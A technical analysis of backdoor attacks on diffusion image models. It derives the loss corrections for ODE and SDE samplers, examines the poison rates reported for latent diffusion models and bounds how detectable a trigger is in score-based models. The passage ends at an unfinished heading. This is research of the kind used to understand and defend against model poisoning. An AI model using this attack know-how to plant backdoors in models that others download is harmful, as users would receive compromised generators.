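With half the correction, an ODE sampler removes only about a sixth as much of the trigger as it should. This is because each step also scales up the image slightly, including the trigger, and much of the correction goes into cancelling that growth.

These errors add up over a run. A simplified calculation, which assumes that the network treats any surplus trigger as ordinary noise, gives a rough estimate of their total. Sampling begins with α̂ at about 0.006 and β̂ very close to 1. With a BadDiffusion network and an ODE sampler, the surplus, measured in multiples of the trigger r, grows by half the increase in ln α̂. By the time α̂ has grown tenfold, roughly a quarter of the way through 1,000 steps, the surplus is ½ ln 10, or 1.15 times the trigger. The image then contains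 about 2.1r, while the poisoned training images at that step contained 0.94r. With the opposite mismatch, a network trained for ODE samplers and run with an SDE sampler, the deficit at the same point is 0.9r, and almost no trigger is left. In both cases, half the correction need not give half the effect, because the network receives images unlike those on which it learned the backdoor.

### An independent derivation from DDIM

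Li, Ma and Cheng (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, arrived at almost the same correction by a different route. Their main interest is in triggers too faint to see, but they also needed a loss that works with fast samplers. They started from DDIM with its randomness set to zero and chose a poisoned process with the same averages as BadDiffusion's. Their loss trains the network to output the noise plus a multiple of the trigger. In the notation used here, the multiple is

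(1 − k_t)/(β̂(t) − k_t β̂(t−1))

This requirement is exact for a DDIM step of finite size, while VillanDiffusion's coefficient is an approximation for very small steps. The difference hardly matters in the standard 1,000-step schedule. Where α̂ is about 0.6, the DDIM formula gives 0.799 and the small-step formula gives 0.800.

The exact formula also shows where the factor of two comes from in discrete steps. For the same transition, an SDE sampler needs a correction of (1 − k_t)β̂(t)/w_t². Since w_t² is the product of β̂(t) − k_t β̂(t−1) and β̂(t) + k_t β̂(t−1), the ODE correction is larger by a factor of 1 + k_t β̂(t−1)/β̂(t). Between neighbouring steps, this factor is just under 2 for most of the run. It falls to 1 at the final sampling step, where both kinds of sampler output their estimate of the clean image, but the correction there is only about 0.005r.

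On CIFAR-10, with a 5% poison rate and the Hat target, Li and colleagues report an MSE of 0.0031 and an FID of 11.76, against 12.80 for their clean model. On CelebA-HQ, with a 30% poison rate and the cat target, the MSE was 0.0046. These results are good evidence that the larger correction works with deterministic sampling, but they do not show that Li and colleagues' loss is better than VillanDiffusion's, because the models were trained from scratch for 400 epochs with optimised triggers.

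Li and colleagues write that their attack is not limited to a specific sampler and name DDIM and DPM-Solver as examples. Both are ODE samplers in the settings that matter here, so the examples support the claim only for ODE samplers. The search for a trigger also depends on an ODE sampler. The training program repeatedly runs a short DDIM chain (ten steps for CIFAR-10, three for CelebA-HQ) and adjusts the trigger to bring the result closer to the target. An SDE sampler would suit neither the loss nor the procedure that produced the trigger.

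### Changing DDIM's randomness

DDIM allows a direct test of the factor of two because its parameter η controls how much fresh noise it adds, and η can change while the weights, schedule and trigger stay the same. At η = 0, DDIM adds no fresh noise and is an ODE sampler. At η = 1, it adds as much as ancestral sampling and, if it visits every step, is the same procedure.

The correction needed between η = 0 and η = 1 follows from the DDIM step. In the limit of small steps, it is VillanDiffusion's formula with ζ = η². At α̂ = 0.6, the correction therefore falls from 0.80r at η = 0 to 0.64r at η = 0.5 and 0.40r at η = 1. Slightly random sampling should do little harm to a backdoor trained for ODE samplers, since its correction is only 4% too large at η = 0.2.

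Chou and colleagues ran this test for VillanDiffusion with the Hat target and a 20% poison rate, comparing a BadDiffusion model with one trained using the ODE version of the loss. Without a backdoor, the MSE for this target is 0.241.

| η | Correction needed at α̂ = 0.6 | MSE, BadDiffusion | MSE, VillanDiffusion trained for ODE samplers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80r | 0.236 | 0.0000389 |
| 1 | 0.40r | 0.0186 | 0.146 |

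Each attack works with the kind of sampler for which its loss is correct. BadDiffusion's MSE at η = 0 is 98% of the value without a backdoor, so the attack fails almost completely. (One passage in the main text of VillanDiffusion states the effect of η on BadDiffusion the wrong way round. The measurements and the discussion in the appendix agree with the derivation.)

The model trained for ODE samplers does not fail as badly at η = 1. Its MSE of 0.146 is about 60% of the value without a backdoor. The simplified calculation above suggests a more thorough failure, because hardly any of the trigger remains in the image after the first quarter of the run. The network evidently recovers the target in some runs or moves part of the way towards it in many. Switching to an SDE sampler would therefore weaken such a backdoor but not reliably disable it, and the backdoor would remain in the weights.

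At η = 1, BadDiffusion's MSE of 0.0186 is low, but with the ancestral sampler and the same poison rate it stayed below 0.001 for every trigger and target that Chou and colleagues tried. Skipped steps may explain the difference, because people mostly use DDIM to generate images in fewer steps. For an SDE sampler on a DDPM schedule, the correction needed is β̂(t)/(1 + k), where k is now the ratio of the signal before and after the whole jump. Between neighbouring steps, k is almost 1, so the correction is about half of β̂. If the sampler takes 20 steps at once near the start of the run, k is about 0.82 and the correction rises to 0.55β̂, about 9% more than BadDiffusion supplies.

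ODE samplers are much less sensitive to skipped steps at this stage. Near the start, where β̂ is almost constant at 1, the exact DDIM formula gives a correction of r for a jump of any moderate length. This may partly explain why the ODE-trained backdoor reached a far lower error in its favourable setting than BadDiffusion did in its own.

Very long jumps change the requirement later in the run. From α̂ = 0.6, a single DDIM jump to α̂ = 0.8 needs 0.71r, and a jump straight to the clean image needs 0.50r. A jump of 20 steps out of 1,000 needs 0.79r, which is close to the trained value of 0.80r. Samplers such as UniPC use several network outputs to follow the curve of the ODE more accurately, so they can take longer steps before the approximation becomes too inaccurate. In the CIFAR-10 baseline, the ODE version of the loss worked almost perfectly with UniPC at the same 20% poison rate. A backdoor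 trained for ODE samplers can therefore keep working when the user switches between them, at least while the steps remain reasonably small.

### One set of weights for both kinds of sampler

VillanDiffusion gives one formula for the loss, but the attacker has to choose ζ before training, and the resulting weights work better with the corresponding class of sampler. Under this scheme, no single backdoor can work exactly with both classes, because the network receives only the noisy image and the step number. The same poisoned image can occur at the same step under either class of sampler, but the two classes need different outputs.

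Training the network on both losses with the same trigger would not solve the problem, because a network that minimises squared error learns the average of two targets for the same input. At α̂ = 0.6 that average is 0.6r, which is 25% too small for an ODE sampler and 50% too large for an SDE sampler. Choosing a different ρ̂ would not remove the conflict either, because the two requirements coincide only where the correction is zero, which means h_t = 0. If h_t were 0 at every step, ρ̂ would stay at its starting value of 0 and the trigger would never appear.

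Two triggers with the same target, one trained with ζ = 1 and the other with ζ = 0, might work where a single trigger does not. Li and colleagues state that their method can implant several trigger-target pairs in one model, which makes this plausible, although their pairs all use the same type of loss. Whoever activates the backdoor would still have to know or guess which sampler the victim uses.

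The attacker cannot control which sampler a user will pick after downloading the weights, so the popular ODE samplers make more attractive targets. Because the attacker has to design the backdoor for one kind of sampler, testing the weights with only one kind can miss it, even if the tester has the right trigger.

The conflict arises only when the trigger is in the starting noise. Many models take a second input, such as a prompt or a picture to edit, and a trigger placed there leaves the noise centred on zero. The poisoned process is then the ordinary process applied to the target, with ρ̂(t) = 0 for all t. The network has to predict only ε, so the loss contains neither r nor ζ. The caption triggers in VillanDiffusion work this way.

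Li and colleagues did the same with pictures in a text-guided editing model. The user supplies a picture with a region masked out and a description of what should fill it. The attacker hides a faint pattern in the part left visible. In poisoned training examples, the network receives the marked picture along with a noisy version of the target and learns to predict the noise. The training program replaces the text with an empty string half the time.

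The empty string is included because, at each step, the sampler in such models computes one output with the text and one without it, then exaggerates the difference to make the image follow the text more closely. If the hidden pattern leads to the same output in both cases, there is no difference to exaggerate, and the text has no influence. After five epochs of fine-tuning on about 10,000 images, which took roughly 30 minutes on one graphics card, the MSE to the Hat target was 0.0069, compared with about 0.45 for models without the backdoor. FID on normal edits was 1.01, against 1.00 for the clean model.

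In principle, this kind of backdoor should work with either class of sampler, because the network predicts noise as an ordinary diffusion model would if it generated only the target. The editing experiment does not test this directly, since it doesn't compare samplers with different amounts of randomness.

### Models outside the framework

The derivation requires every noisy image to be a multiple of the clean one plus Gaussian noise. DDPMs, NCSNs and LDMs satisfy this requirement, but some diffusion models do not. Chou and colleagues name two kinds that VillanDiffusion does not cover, cold diffusion and soft diffusion.

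Cold diffusion replaces the noise with another form of damage, such as blurring the image or masking parts of it, and trains a network to restore the original. Without Gaussian noise, there is no score of the noisy data and no noise prediction to which an attacker could add a multiple of r. The attacker would have to start from the restoration procedure and work out which network outputs would turn a marked starting image into the target.

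Soft diffusion adds noise and also applies an operation such as a blur, which affects fine details more than coarse ones. α̂(t) and the ratio α̂′/α̂ in the ODE formula then become matrices instead of numbers. Computing the ratio requires inverting the blur, which is numerically unstable once the blur has removed most of the fine detail. A similar correction may still exist, but VillanDiffusion's coefficients do not provide it.

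## Image triggers in latent diffusion models

An LDM adds and removes noise in the same way as a DDPM, so VillanDiffusion's loss needs no new term for it. But the denoising network receives latent codes instead of pixels, so the attacker has to use the encoder to convert the target y and the stamped photograph r into codes. The decoder then converts the network's output back into an image. VillanDiffusion found that the attack can work on an LDM, but only at much higher poison rates than on a pixel-space model.

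### The trigger as a code

Let E be the encoder and D the decoder. A clean training example is then E(x) and the target is E(y). For the triggered photograph, the obvious method is to stamp the pixels first and encode the result:

r = E(M ⊙ g + (1 − M) ⊙ x)

The poisoned code at step t is α̂(t)E(y) + ρ̂(t)r + β̂(t)ε, and the network must output the noise plus the same multiple of r as in a DDPM. The derivation still holds because it treats y and r as arrays of numbers, which do not have to be images.

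Chou and colleagues do not specify in their paper how they encoded the trigger and the target. In the instructions for their released code, they train the LDM on a dataset called CELEBA-HQ-LATENT, which suggests that they encoded the portraits before training. The instructions do not explain how to make the triggered codes. Stamping the trigger onto each portrait before encoding it is the most likely method, but an attacker could also encode the trigger separately and paste its code into a portrait's code, or draw a pattern directly in the latent space.

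These methods give different results because the encoder is nonlinear. If M′ is the mask shrunk to the size of the code, then in general

E(M ⊙ g + (1 − M) ⊙ x) ≠ M′ ⊙ E(g) + (1 − M′) ⊙ E(x)

The encoder in this experiment reduces each side of the image by a factor of four, and three numbers replace the 48 colour values in each block of 4 by 4 pixels. Where the edge of a stop sign cuts through a block, the three numbers depend on both the sign and the face beside it. The encoder's convolutions spread the sign's effect to neighbouring positions, and its attention layer lets every position depend on the whole image. The effect of a patch therefore may not stay within one area of the code, and the same stop sign produces somewhat different codes on different portraits.

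In a DDPM, the attacker can add a stop sign to the starting noise without changing the other pixels by setting the trigger's background to zero. In a latent diffusion model, the encoder doesn't generally turn a blank background into zeros, so adding the encoded trigger shifts the noise everywhere, though this doesn't prevent the attack.

The attacker also needs access to the starting latent. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues supply sample code with the attacked model from *Latent Diffusion Models (LDM)*. The code draws a random array of the right size, runs the denoising network, and decodes the result. It never uses the encoder, so someone who generates portraits this way supplies no picture that could contain a stop sign. An editing tool that encodes the user's picture could introduce the trigger, but the inpainting example in Chou and colleagues' instructions uses a CIFAR-10 DDPM, and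 success there does not guarantee success in latent space. Text triggers avoid the problem because the prompt does not pass through the autoencoder.

The autoencoder can stay clean because Rombach and colleagues store it separately from the denoising network, and an attacker who trains on precomputed latent codes changes only the denoising network. A user who compared the autoencoder with the original file would find no difference, and replacing it with a fresh copy would not remove the backdoor. Given a picture with a stop sign, the autoencoder would return the same picture with small reconstruction errors, as a clean one should.

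### How exactly the decoder can reproduce the target

Even a perfect backdoor can only make the denoising network produce E(y), which the decoder turns into D(E(y)), so the autoencoder's errors remain in the output. ablattmann's *Latent Diffusion Models*, the documentation of the original code, lists an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 27.43 decibels for an autoencoder of this type on ordinary validation images, with a standard deviation of 4.26. For pixel values between 0 and 1, this ratio is −10 log₁₀(MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error. An image with the average ratio therefore has an MSE of about 0.0018, and ratios within one standard deviation of the average correspond to MSEs from about 0.0007 to 0.0048.

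The successful attacks on the LDM did better than this average. Chou and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.00105 for the Hat target and 0.000312 for the Cat target, or 29.8 and 35.1 decibels. These two pictures are probably easier to compress than a typical photograph. The Hat attack on the CIFAR-10 DDPM reached an MSE of 0.000073 at a 50% poison rate, about a fourteenth of the LDM's error. The comparison is rough because the images differ in size, but the decoder would be expected to cause a small remaining error. This error makes no practical difference to the attacker, because a person would still see the hat or the cat in the output.

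The decoder can also remove small errors in the denoising network's output. This type of autoencoder has a list of 8,192 learned vectors, and before decoding it replaces the three numbers at each position with the nearest vector on the list. If the denoising network's output is close enough to E(y), the autoencoder picks the right vector at every position and the picture is identical to D(E(y)). The remaining MSE then comes entirely from the autoencoder. Measuring the distance to D(E(y)) as well as to y would separate the autoencoder's error from the backdoor's.

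### The experiment on portraits

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the public LDM for CelebA-HQ for 2,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0002. They tested two trigger-target pairs, eyeglasses with the cat and a stop sign with the hat, using four ODE samplers and a single training run for each setting. Their published training command specifies the ODE version of the loss, a batch size of 16, and 20 sampling steps with UniPC. CelebA-HQ contains 30,000 portraits, so 2,000 epochs on the full dataset would take 3.75 million updates at that batch size.

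Chou and colleagues probably misstate the image size. They give 512 by 512 pixels for the images and 64 by 64 for the latents, which implies that the autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight. But the model they name is a 256-pixel model whose autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of four, so a 64 by 64 latent becomes a 256 by 256 image. In their released instructions, they also load a checkpoint called LDM-CELEBA-HQ-256 and keep the portraits in a folder called celeba_hq_256. The 512-pixel figure may have come from their work with Stable Diffusion, which they run at that size and whose autoencoder does shrink each side by eight.

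With UniPC, the eyeglasses attack failed at most of the poison rates. Chou and colleagues report an MSE of 0.384 at 30%, 0.383 at 50% and 0.372 at 70%, all close to the 0.385 of a clean pixel-space model for the same target. At 90%, the MSE fell to 0.000312. The stop sign attack needed less poison. It failed at 50%, with an MSE of 0.251, but its MSE fell to 0.00105 at 70%.

These averages allow for little mixing of successful and failed outputs. If every output were either a perfect cat or a complete miss, the drop from 0.384 to 0.372 would mean that about 3% of outputs were cats at a 70% poison rate. At 90%, fewer than one output in a thousand could have missed completely. For the hat at 70%, at most about four in a thousand could have.

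On CIFAR-10, the MSE for the stop sign and the hat fell gradually between poison rates of 5% and 20%. The LDM results contain no intermediate MSE values. The threshold could lie anywhere between 70% and 90% for the eyeglasses and between 50% and 70% for the stop sign, and the tested rates are too far apart to show how abrupt the change is.

At a 90% poison rate, the backdoor may supply fewer than half of the loss terms, because an example can contribute to both the ordinary and backdoor losses. In the LDM command, Chou and colleagues set a "clean rate" of 1 alongside a poison rate of 0.9. If the two settings work independently, every example contributes to the ordinary loss and 90% also contribute to the backdoor loss, so the backdoor would account for 47% of all the loss terms. At a 70% poison rate, it would account for 41%.

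On that reading, a fairly small change in the training mixture takes the attack from complete failure to almost complete success. If the backdoor examples replace clean ones instead, the change is larger, because the clean share falls from 30% to 10%. The CIFAR-10 model names in the instructions also include a clean rate of 1, so this setting alone does not explain why the LDM needs more poisoned data.

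A 90% rate is not in itself an obstacle for an attacker who controls training, because the attacker chooses the data and can repeat the backdoor loss as often as necessary. It may reduce the quality of normal images, an effect that depended heavily on the trigger and target on CIFAR-10. The high threshold is more important as evidence that a loss derived for both model families can be much harder to apply to one of them.

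### Comparison with a pixel-space model on the same faces

Chou and colleagues also attacked a pixel-space DDPM trained on CelebA-HQ. The attack mostly needed a poison rate of 20 to 30%, although some combinations of rate and sampler were exceptions. Because each setting was run only once, we can't tell whether the exceptions come from the sampler or an unlucky training run. BadDiffusion, with the loss for SDE samplers, also needed only a 20% rate for the eyeglasses and the cat.

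The experiments on the two models differed in several ways besides the use of an autoencoder.

| | Pixel-space DDPM | LDM |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 256 × 256 | Probably 256 × 256 |
| Numbers the network denoises | 196,608 | 12,288 |
| Learning rate | 0.00008 | 0.0002 |
| Training | 1,500 epochs | 2,000 epochs |
| Runs per setting | 1 | 1 |
| Poison rate needed | Mostly 20–30% | 70% (stop sign to hat), 90% (eyeglasses to cat) |

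If the LDM did produce 256-pixel images, both models' finished images were the same size, and only the arrays inside the diffusion process differed in size. The LDM's learning rate was two and a half times the other model's. In the released code, Chou and colleagues recommend 0.0002 for images of 32 by 32 pixels and 0.00008 for larger ones, so the LDM used the small-image setting. A high learning rate can speed up training or make it unstable. The two models also started from different pre-trained networks, which may not be equally easy to change.

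The comparison is therefore suggestive but not controlled. A single bad run is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the gap is large and both trigger-target pairs needed a high poisoning rate. Longer training should also have helped the LDM. But the learning rate could account for some or all of the gap, so attributing it to the latent space would require training both models under the same conditions.

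### Possible reasons for the high threshold

The LDM's failure to produce the target probably wasn't caused by too little exposure to the backdoor. At a 30% poison rate, 2,000 epochs on 30,000 portraits would include 18 million backdoor examples. BadDiffusion succeeded on CIFAR-10 with about 500,000, one thirty-sixth as many, using a 20% rate and 50 epochs. Portraits are harder than CIFAR-10 images, but showing no sign of the target after so much training suggests a different kind of problem.

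A trigger may be harder for the network to detect in latent space than in pixel space, unless the encoder increases the trigger's contrast. An LDM's latent has a sixteenth as many values as the image, and each carries noise of the same variance as a pixel in a DDPM. A trigger that covers a given part of the picture therefore covers about a sixteenth as many values, and the noise in their average has four times the standard deviation.

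However, the results do not fit the simplest version of this hypothesis, in which the network can't distinguish poisoned inputs from clean ones at all. Such a network would learn one distribution containing both portraits and cats, and would produce cats in some runs whether or not the trigger was present. At a 50% poison rate, a third to a half of its outputs would be cats, depending on how the clean and poisoned losses were combined, and the MSE would be between about 0.19 and 0.26. The measured MSE was 0.383, so the network must have distinguished the two kinds of training example and then treated the triggered inputs in the test as clean.

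This could happen if the network learned the wrong cue. In the poisoned examples, r contains a whole portrait as well as the trigger. At the noisiest steps, a clean example is almost pure noise, while a poisoned one still contains a portrait at full strength. The network could therefore rely mostly on the portrait, rather than the eyeglasses, to identify poisoned examples. If the test started from noise plus only the trigger, the portrait would be missing and the model would generate an ordinary face.

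The same shortcut exists in pixel space, where the attack still worked at 20 to 30%, but there the trigger's pixels are the same with or without a portrait behind them. In an LDM the surroundings affect the trigger's code, so a network that learned to recognise eyeglasses on a face might not recognise them on a blank background. A higher poison rate could help by making the network more likely to treat unfamiliar inputs as poisoned. This explanation is speculative, but an experimenter could easily check it by starting some runs from the code of a complete portrait with the trigger stamped on it. If the cat appeared at a 50% rate in those runs, that would mean the network had learned the backdoor and the original test had failed to activate it.

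Training with the trigger alone as r would be another check. The released code appears to allow this, since Chou and colleagues' command for the score-based model includes an option named R_trigger_only. Their command for the LDM does not include that option.

The choice of ρ̂(t) could matter too. The experiment name in the LDM command contains "BadDiff", which suggests that the trigger's weight follows BadDiffusion's rule, 1 − α̂(t). Under this rule, the trigger fades faster than the noise as sampling proceeds. When α̂ is 0.8 and β̂ is 0.6, the trigger's weight is 0.2, a third of the noise level. Setting ρ̂(t) = β̂(t) would raise it to 0.6. If the latent trigger is hard to detect, keeping it stronger for longer might lower the threshold, although the network would have to remove more of it in later steps.

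The difference between the two pairs may come from the triggers. Eyeglasses are common in portraits, and an encoder trained on natural images may give a drawing of glasses a code similar to that of real ones. Clean training examples would then teach the network to treat such a code as part of an ordinary face. The stop sign would be more distinctive because the portraits don't contain any. But the eyeglasses worked well in pixel space at a 20% rate, while the grey box with the hat needed 30%, so a natural-looking trigger isn't always a disadvantage.

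The targets could also be responsible, since each trigger was tested with only one of them. The BadDiffusion supplement (Chou, 2023) suggests that complex targets may be no harder than simple ones. But its evidence is about damage to normal images in a pixel-space model, not how easily an LDM learns the latent code of a cat. Testing the eyeglasses with the hat and the stop sign with the cat would separate the effect of the trigger from that of the target.

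The exact thresholds may be due to chance. Training may switch from failure to success at an unpredictable moment, and the poison rate may only affect how soon this is likely to happen. The command published by Chou and colleagues saves the model after every epoch, so anyone who repeats the experiment could measure the MSE throughout training. Sudden drops at different times in repeated runs would support this explanation. If the MSE stayed near 0.38 in every run at a 70% poison rate but dropped in every run at 90%, the threshold would be much better established.

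Later work on related questions has not isolated the effect of the latent space. Lin and colleagues' benchmark groups VillanDiffusion's image-trigger attack with the unconditional attacks and does not separate pixel-space models from LDMs. *UIBDiffusion* (Han, 2025) reports a 100% success rate on 256-pixel CelebA-HQ images with a learned trigger and the cat as the target, at a poison rate of only 20%. A high poison rate is therefore not always necessary for these faces and this target, but the experiment used the loss for SDE samplers and only 50 epochs, so it does not explain why the LDM needed 90%.

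An attacker can also manipulate the internal representation directly, without relying on how an encoder translates a stamp. *BadRSSD* (Wang, 2026) attacks self-supervised diffusion models, which learn useful image features by removing noise from latents. The attack uses principal component analysis, which describes data by the directions in which they vary most, and trains the model to move the representations of triggered images towards that of the target image in the resulting space. A similar loss might make triggers more distinctive in an ordinary LDM, but *BadRSSD* attacks a different kind of model and does not test the threshold that Chou and colleagues found.

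## Score-based models whose noise grows very large

An NCSN works directly on pixels, so a stop-sign trigger keeps its shape, whereas an LDM's encoder changes the trigger's form. But while an LDM uses the same noise schedule as a DDPM, an NCSN never shrinks the signal and instead adds noise until it obscures the image. This makes the NCSN a harder test of whether one attack method suits every diffusion model, because a network can only respond to a trigger it can detect under the noise. Chou and colleagues attacked an NCSN trained on CIFAR-10 and report that the backdoor worked about 70% of the time, far less reliably than on a DDPM.

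### Why the noise hides the trigger

Since α̂(t) is always 1 in an NCSN, VillanDiffusion's poisoned process becomes

x′_t = y + ρ̂(t)r + β̂(t)ε

Let σ_T stand for β̂(T), the noise level at which sampling starts. If the weight ρ̂ of the trigger r ends at 1, the last poisoned state in an NCSN is y + r + σ_Tε, where the target y still has its full weight of 1. In a DDPM, the last poisoned state is about 0.006y + r + ε, so almost none of the target remains.

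A clean NCSN has a similar problem. Its training images at the last step are centred on x_0, while the sampler starts from noise centred on zero. The designers solve this by making σ_T so large that the two distributions are practically indistinguishable. For example, σ_T defaults to 50 in torchdiff, a software library for diffusion models, while pixel values usually lie between −1 and 1 or between 0 and 1.

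Noise large enough to hide every training image works against the attacker because it also hides the trigger, which is an image with pixel values in the same range. In a DDPM, by contrast, the training images disappear because the schedule shrinks them, and the attacker can add the trigger without shrinking it.

The network can also learn to rely on the leftover target during training. Every poisoned example at a high noise level contains both the trigger and the target y, which is always the same picture, so the network can use either to recognise a poisoned example. But only the trigger is present when sampling starts. If the two are similar in strength, much of the signal the network learned to use is then missing.

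### An upper limit on the attack

The ratio of trigger to noise limits what any such backdoor can achieve, however the attacker trains it. This limit follows from a standard result about Gaussian distributions, though Chou and colleagues do not derive it.

If the trigger affects only the starting state x_T, the network and sampler are the same with and without it, and any fresh noise is independent of the trigger. Generation then amounts to a test on x_T, where the result is whether the target appears. It cannot distinguish triggered from ordinary starts better than the best possible statistical test on x_T.

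Let r now be the shift in the starting mean, which is the trigger without a photograph. An ordinary start is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_T in every pixel value, and a triggered start has mean r instead. The two distributions differ only along r, so a test can reduce x_T to its component in that direction. This component is a single number with standard deviation σ_T, and its mean is 0 for an ordinary start and ‖r‖, the length of r, for a triggered one.

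The best way to separate the two cases is to check whether the number exceeds ‖r‖/2. It does so with probability Φ(‖r‖/(2σ_T)) when the trigger is present and 1 − Φ(‖r‖/(2σ_T)) when it is absent, where Φ is the normal distribution function. No other test gives a larger difference, so

P(target with trigger) − P(target without trigger) ≤ 2Φ(‖r‖/(2σ_T)) − 1

If none of the stop sign's 588 values exceeds 1 in absolute value, the norm ‖r‖ is at most √588, about 24. A trigger that filled a whole CIFAR-10 image could have a norm of up to 55.

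The gap alone understates the difficulty of the attack, because the attacker also needs the target to be rare in normal use. If the target appears in a fraction *a* of ordinary outputs, the success rate with the trigger is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*a*) + ‖r‖/σ_T). The last column of the table uses this formula with *a* = 1%.

| Starting noise σ_T | Largest gap, norm 24 | Largest gap, norm 55 | Highest success rate, norm 24, with 1% false activations |
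|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 3% |

The limit does not prevent the attack at σ_T = 1, as in a DDPM, but at σ_T = 50 a stop-sign trigger at its normal strength is nearly useless. To produce the target in 70% of triggered runs, the model would also have to produce it in 52% of ordinary runs, which any user would notice. A higher poison rate or longer training would not help, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the two kinds of run apart.

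Larger images do not help much either, since the noise usually grows with them. The documentation for Hugging Face's *ScoreSdeVeScheduler*, a widely available NCSN sampler, lists a default σ_T of 1,348, which suits images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A stop sign that covered the same share of such an image as it does in a CIFAR-10 image would have a norm of up to 776, and the largest possible gap would be 0.23.

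The limit does not apply if the trigger also enters later in the run, as in TrojDiff, whose sampler uses the trigger at every step. Inpainting methods often put the undamaged part of the user's picture back into the image at every noise level, so a trigger in that part becomes easier to detect as the noise falls, but by then the network may already have fixed the coarse structure of the output. If an attacker can set the starting state directly, it is simpler to make the trigger much stronger than any ordinary picture.

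### The scale of the trigger in the released code

Whether the limit matters for Chou and colleagues' experiment depends on σ_T and on how strongly they added the stop sign. They give a training command for the NCSN in their *Code Repo for the NeurIPS 2023 paper "VillanDiffusion"*, but they do not specify σ_T in the command or the accompanying instructions. The command starts from a clean model, *NCSN_CIFAR10_my*, which newsyctw published on Hugging Face with its own scheduler settings. Chou and colleagues also set an option named ve_scale to 1 in the command, but they do not explain in the instructions what it scales.

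To reach the reported 70% success rate with no more than 1% false activations, the shift in the mean must be at least 2.85 times σ_T. Since the stop sign has norm 24, either σ_T was below about 8.4 or the experiment used an amplified trigger. If σ_T was 50, the trigger was amplified at least sixfold.

Amplification is the likelier explanation, judging by the names in the command. The results folder for the NCSN has "TrojDiff" in its name and an option called psi is 0, whereas the LDM command has "BadDiff" in the folder name and a psi of 1. This suggests that the NCSN attack followed TrojDiff in keeping the trigger in proportion to the noise. With ρ̂(t) = β̂(t), the poisoned image is

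x′_t = y + β̂(t)(r + ε)

and the starting state is σ_T(r + ε). The shift is then 24 times the noise level whatever σ_T is, so the trigger is as easy to detect as in a DDPM. This choice breaks the rule that ρ̂ should end at 1, but the rule only ensures that training and activation use the same trigger strength. The attack still works in principle if the person who activates it also multiplies the stop sign by σ_T.

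The choice also simplifies the loss, because VillanDiffusion's general formula then requires the network to output ε + ½r at every noise level for an SDE sampler. If ρ̂ instead rose from 0 to 1 in proportion to the noise, the extra term would be r/(2σ_T), or 0.01r at σ_T = 50. The network would have to detect a trigger obscured by noise and then change its output by a barely measurable amount.

However, a user could not introduce an amplified trigger by submitting a marked photograph. At σ_T = 50, the stop sign in the starting state would have values of up to 50, which no ordinary image file can contain. Only someone with direct control of the starting noise could activate the backdoor.

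### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Chou and colleagues first trained a clean NCSN from scratch for 800 epochs. Its FID of 10.87 is mediocre for this kind of model, as Song and colleagues' best score-based model reached 2.20 on the same dataset. Chou and colleagues then fine-tuned their NCSN for 46,875 steps with the stop sign as the trigger and the hat as the target. With the released command's batch size of 128, this is six million training examples.

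They also added training examples in which the trigger has no background image, because the stop sign appears without a photograph at activation. The augment rate controls how many of these examples they added, separately from the poison rate.

The table compares the attacks on the NCSN and the DDPM with the same dataset, trigger and target. The DDPM results use the UniPC sampler, while the others use the NCSN's own SDE sampler.

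| Model | Poison rate | Augment rate | MSE to target | FID | FID of clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSN | 10% | 0.7 | 0.107 | 12.25 | 10.87 |
| NCSN | 5–30% | 7 | About 0.100 | 17–18 | 10.87 |
| DDPM | 10% | None | 0.0123 | 8.95 | 11.15 |
| DDPM | 20% | None | 0.000125 | 8.97 | 11.15 |

The MSE of 0.107 is 44% of the 0.241 that Chou and colleagues measured for this target without a backdoor. The trigger clearly has an effect, but the error is more than 800 times that of the DDPM at a 20% poison rate. Structural similarity was only 0.459, compared with 0.92 for the DDPM at a 10% poison rate.

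Raising the NCSN's poison rate from 5% to 30% had almost no effect. This may be because the backdoor's share of the training examples changed little. If the augment rate, like the poison rate, is relative to the size of the dataset, an augment rate of 0.7 adds 35,000 examples to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, while the poison rate adds 2,500 to 15,000. If all of these are added to the clean images rather than replacing some of them, the backdoor's total share rises only from 43% to 50%.

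On this reading, the "10%" in the NCSN results is not comparable with the 10% in the DDPM results, because backdoor examples of one kind or the other make up about 44% of the NCSN's training data. The released command sets a poison rate of 98% and includes an option that removes the background from every poisoned example. That rate matches none of those in the paper, but it gives a similar total share of backdoor examples, about 49%.

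An augment rate of 7 would raise the backdoor's share to about 88%. The MSE fell by only 0.007, while FID rose by five or six points, as expected with so few clean examples. A shortage of backdoor examples therefore probably doesn't explain the weak result. Even at the lower augment rate, the network would have seen about 2.7 million of them, more than five times as many as BadDiffusion needed on the same dataset.

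### How successful the attack was

Chou and colleagues count score-based models among those they successfully backdoored, based on a success rate of about 70%. The average MSE of 0.107 suggests that their threshold for a hit was fairly generous. If 70% of the outputs had been exact copies of the hat and the rest had been ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the average would have been about 0.072. For it to reach 0.107, the hits must have had an average error of about 0.05, or the misses must have been further from the hat than ordinary images are.

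The structural similarity also suggests that the hits were imperfect. If 70% of the outputs had been exact copies, the average similarity would have been about 0.70 or higher, unless the misses had negative values. Faint noise could explain part of the shortfall but would add almost nothing to the MSE. If every output had been either an exact hat or an ordinary image, an MSE of 0.107 would correspond to a success rate of only 56%.

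It is fairer to call the attack on the NCSN partly successful. A clean model would practically never draw this hat, so even a 56% success rate would show that the fine-tuning had implanted a backdoor. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can try several times. But Chou and colleagues require a backdoored model to reproduce the exact target when the trigger is present, and the NCSN often did not. The DDPM met this standard with less poisoned data and no extra trigger-only examples.

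The effect on normal images is also uncertain. The FID increase of 1.38 is small, but the clean model was far from the best possible quality and, as in the BadDiffusion experiments, did not receive fine-tuning comparable to the backdoored model's.

All of this evidence comes from one dataset, one trigger-target pair and one kind of sampler, with a single run for each setting. Chou and colleagues did not test an ODE sampler on the NCSN, so the conflict between the two versions of the loss has not been measured for this family. An, Chou and colleagues (2024) later included backdoored NCSNs in their tests of a defence in *Elijah*, but this is not an independent replication because the two papers share an author. Han has since attacked NCSNs with a learned trigger.

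### Possible causes of the partial success

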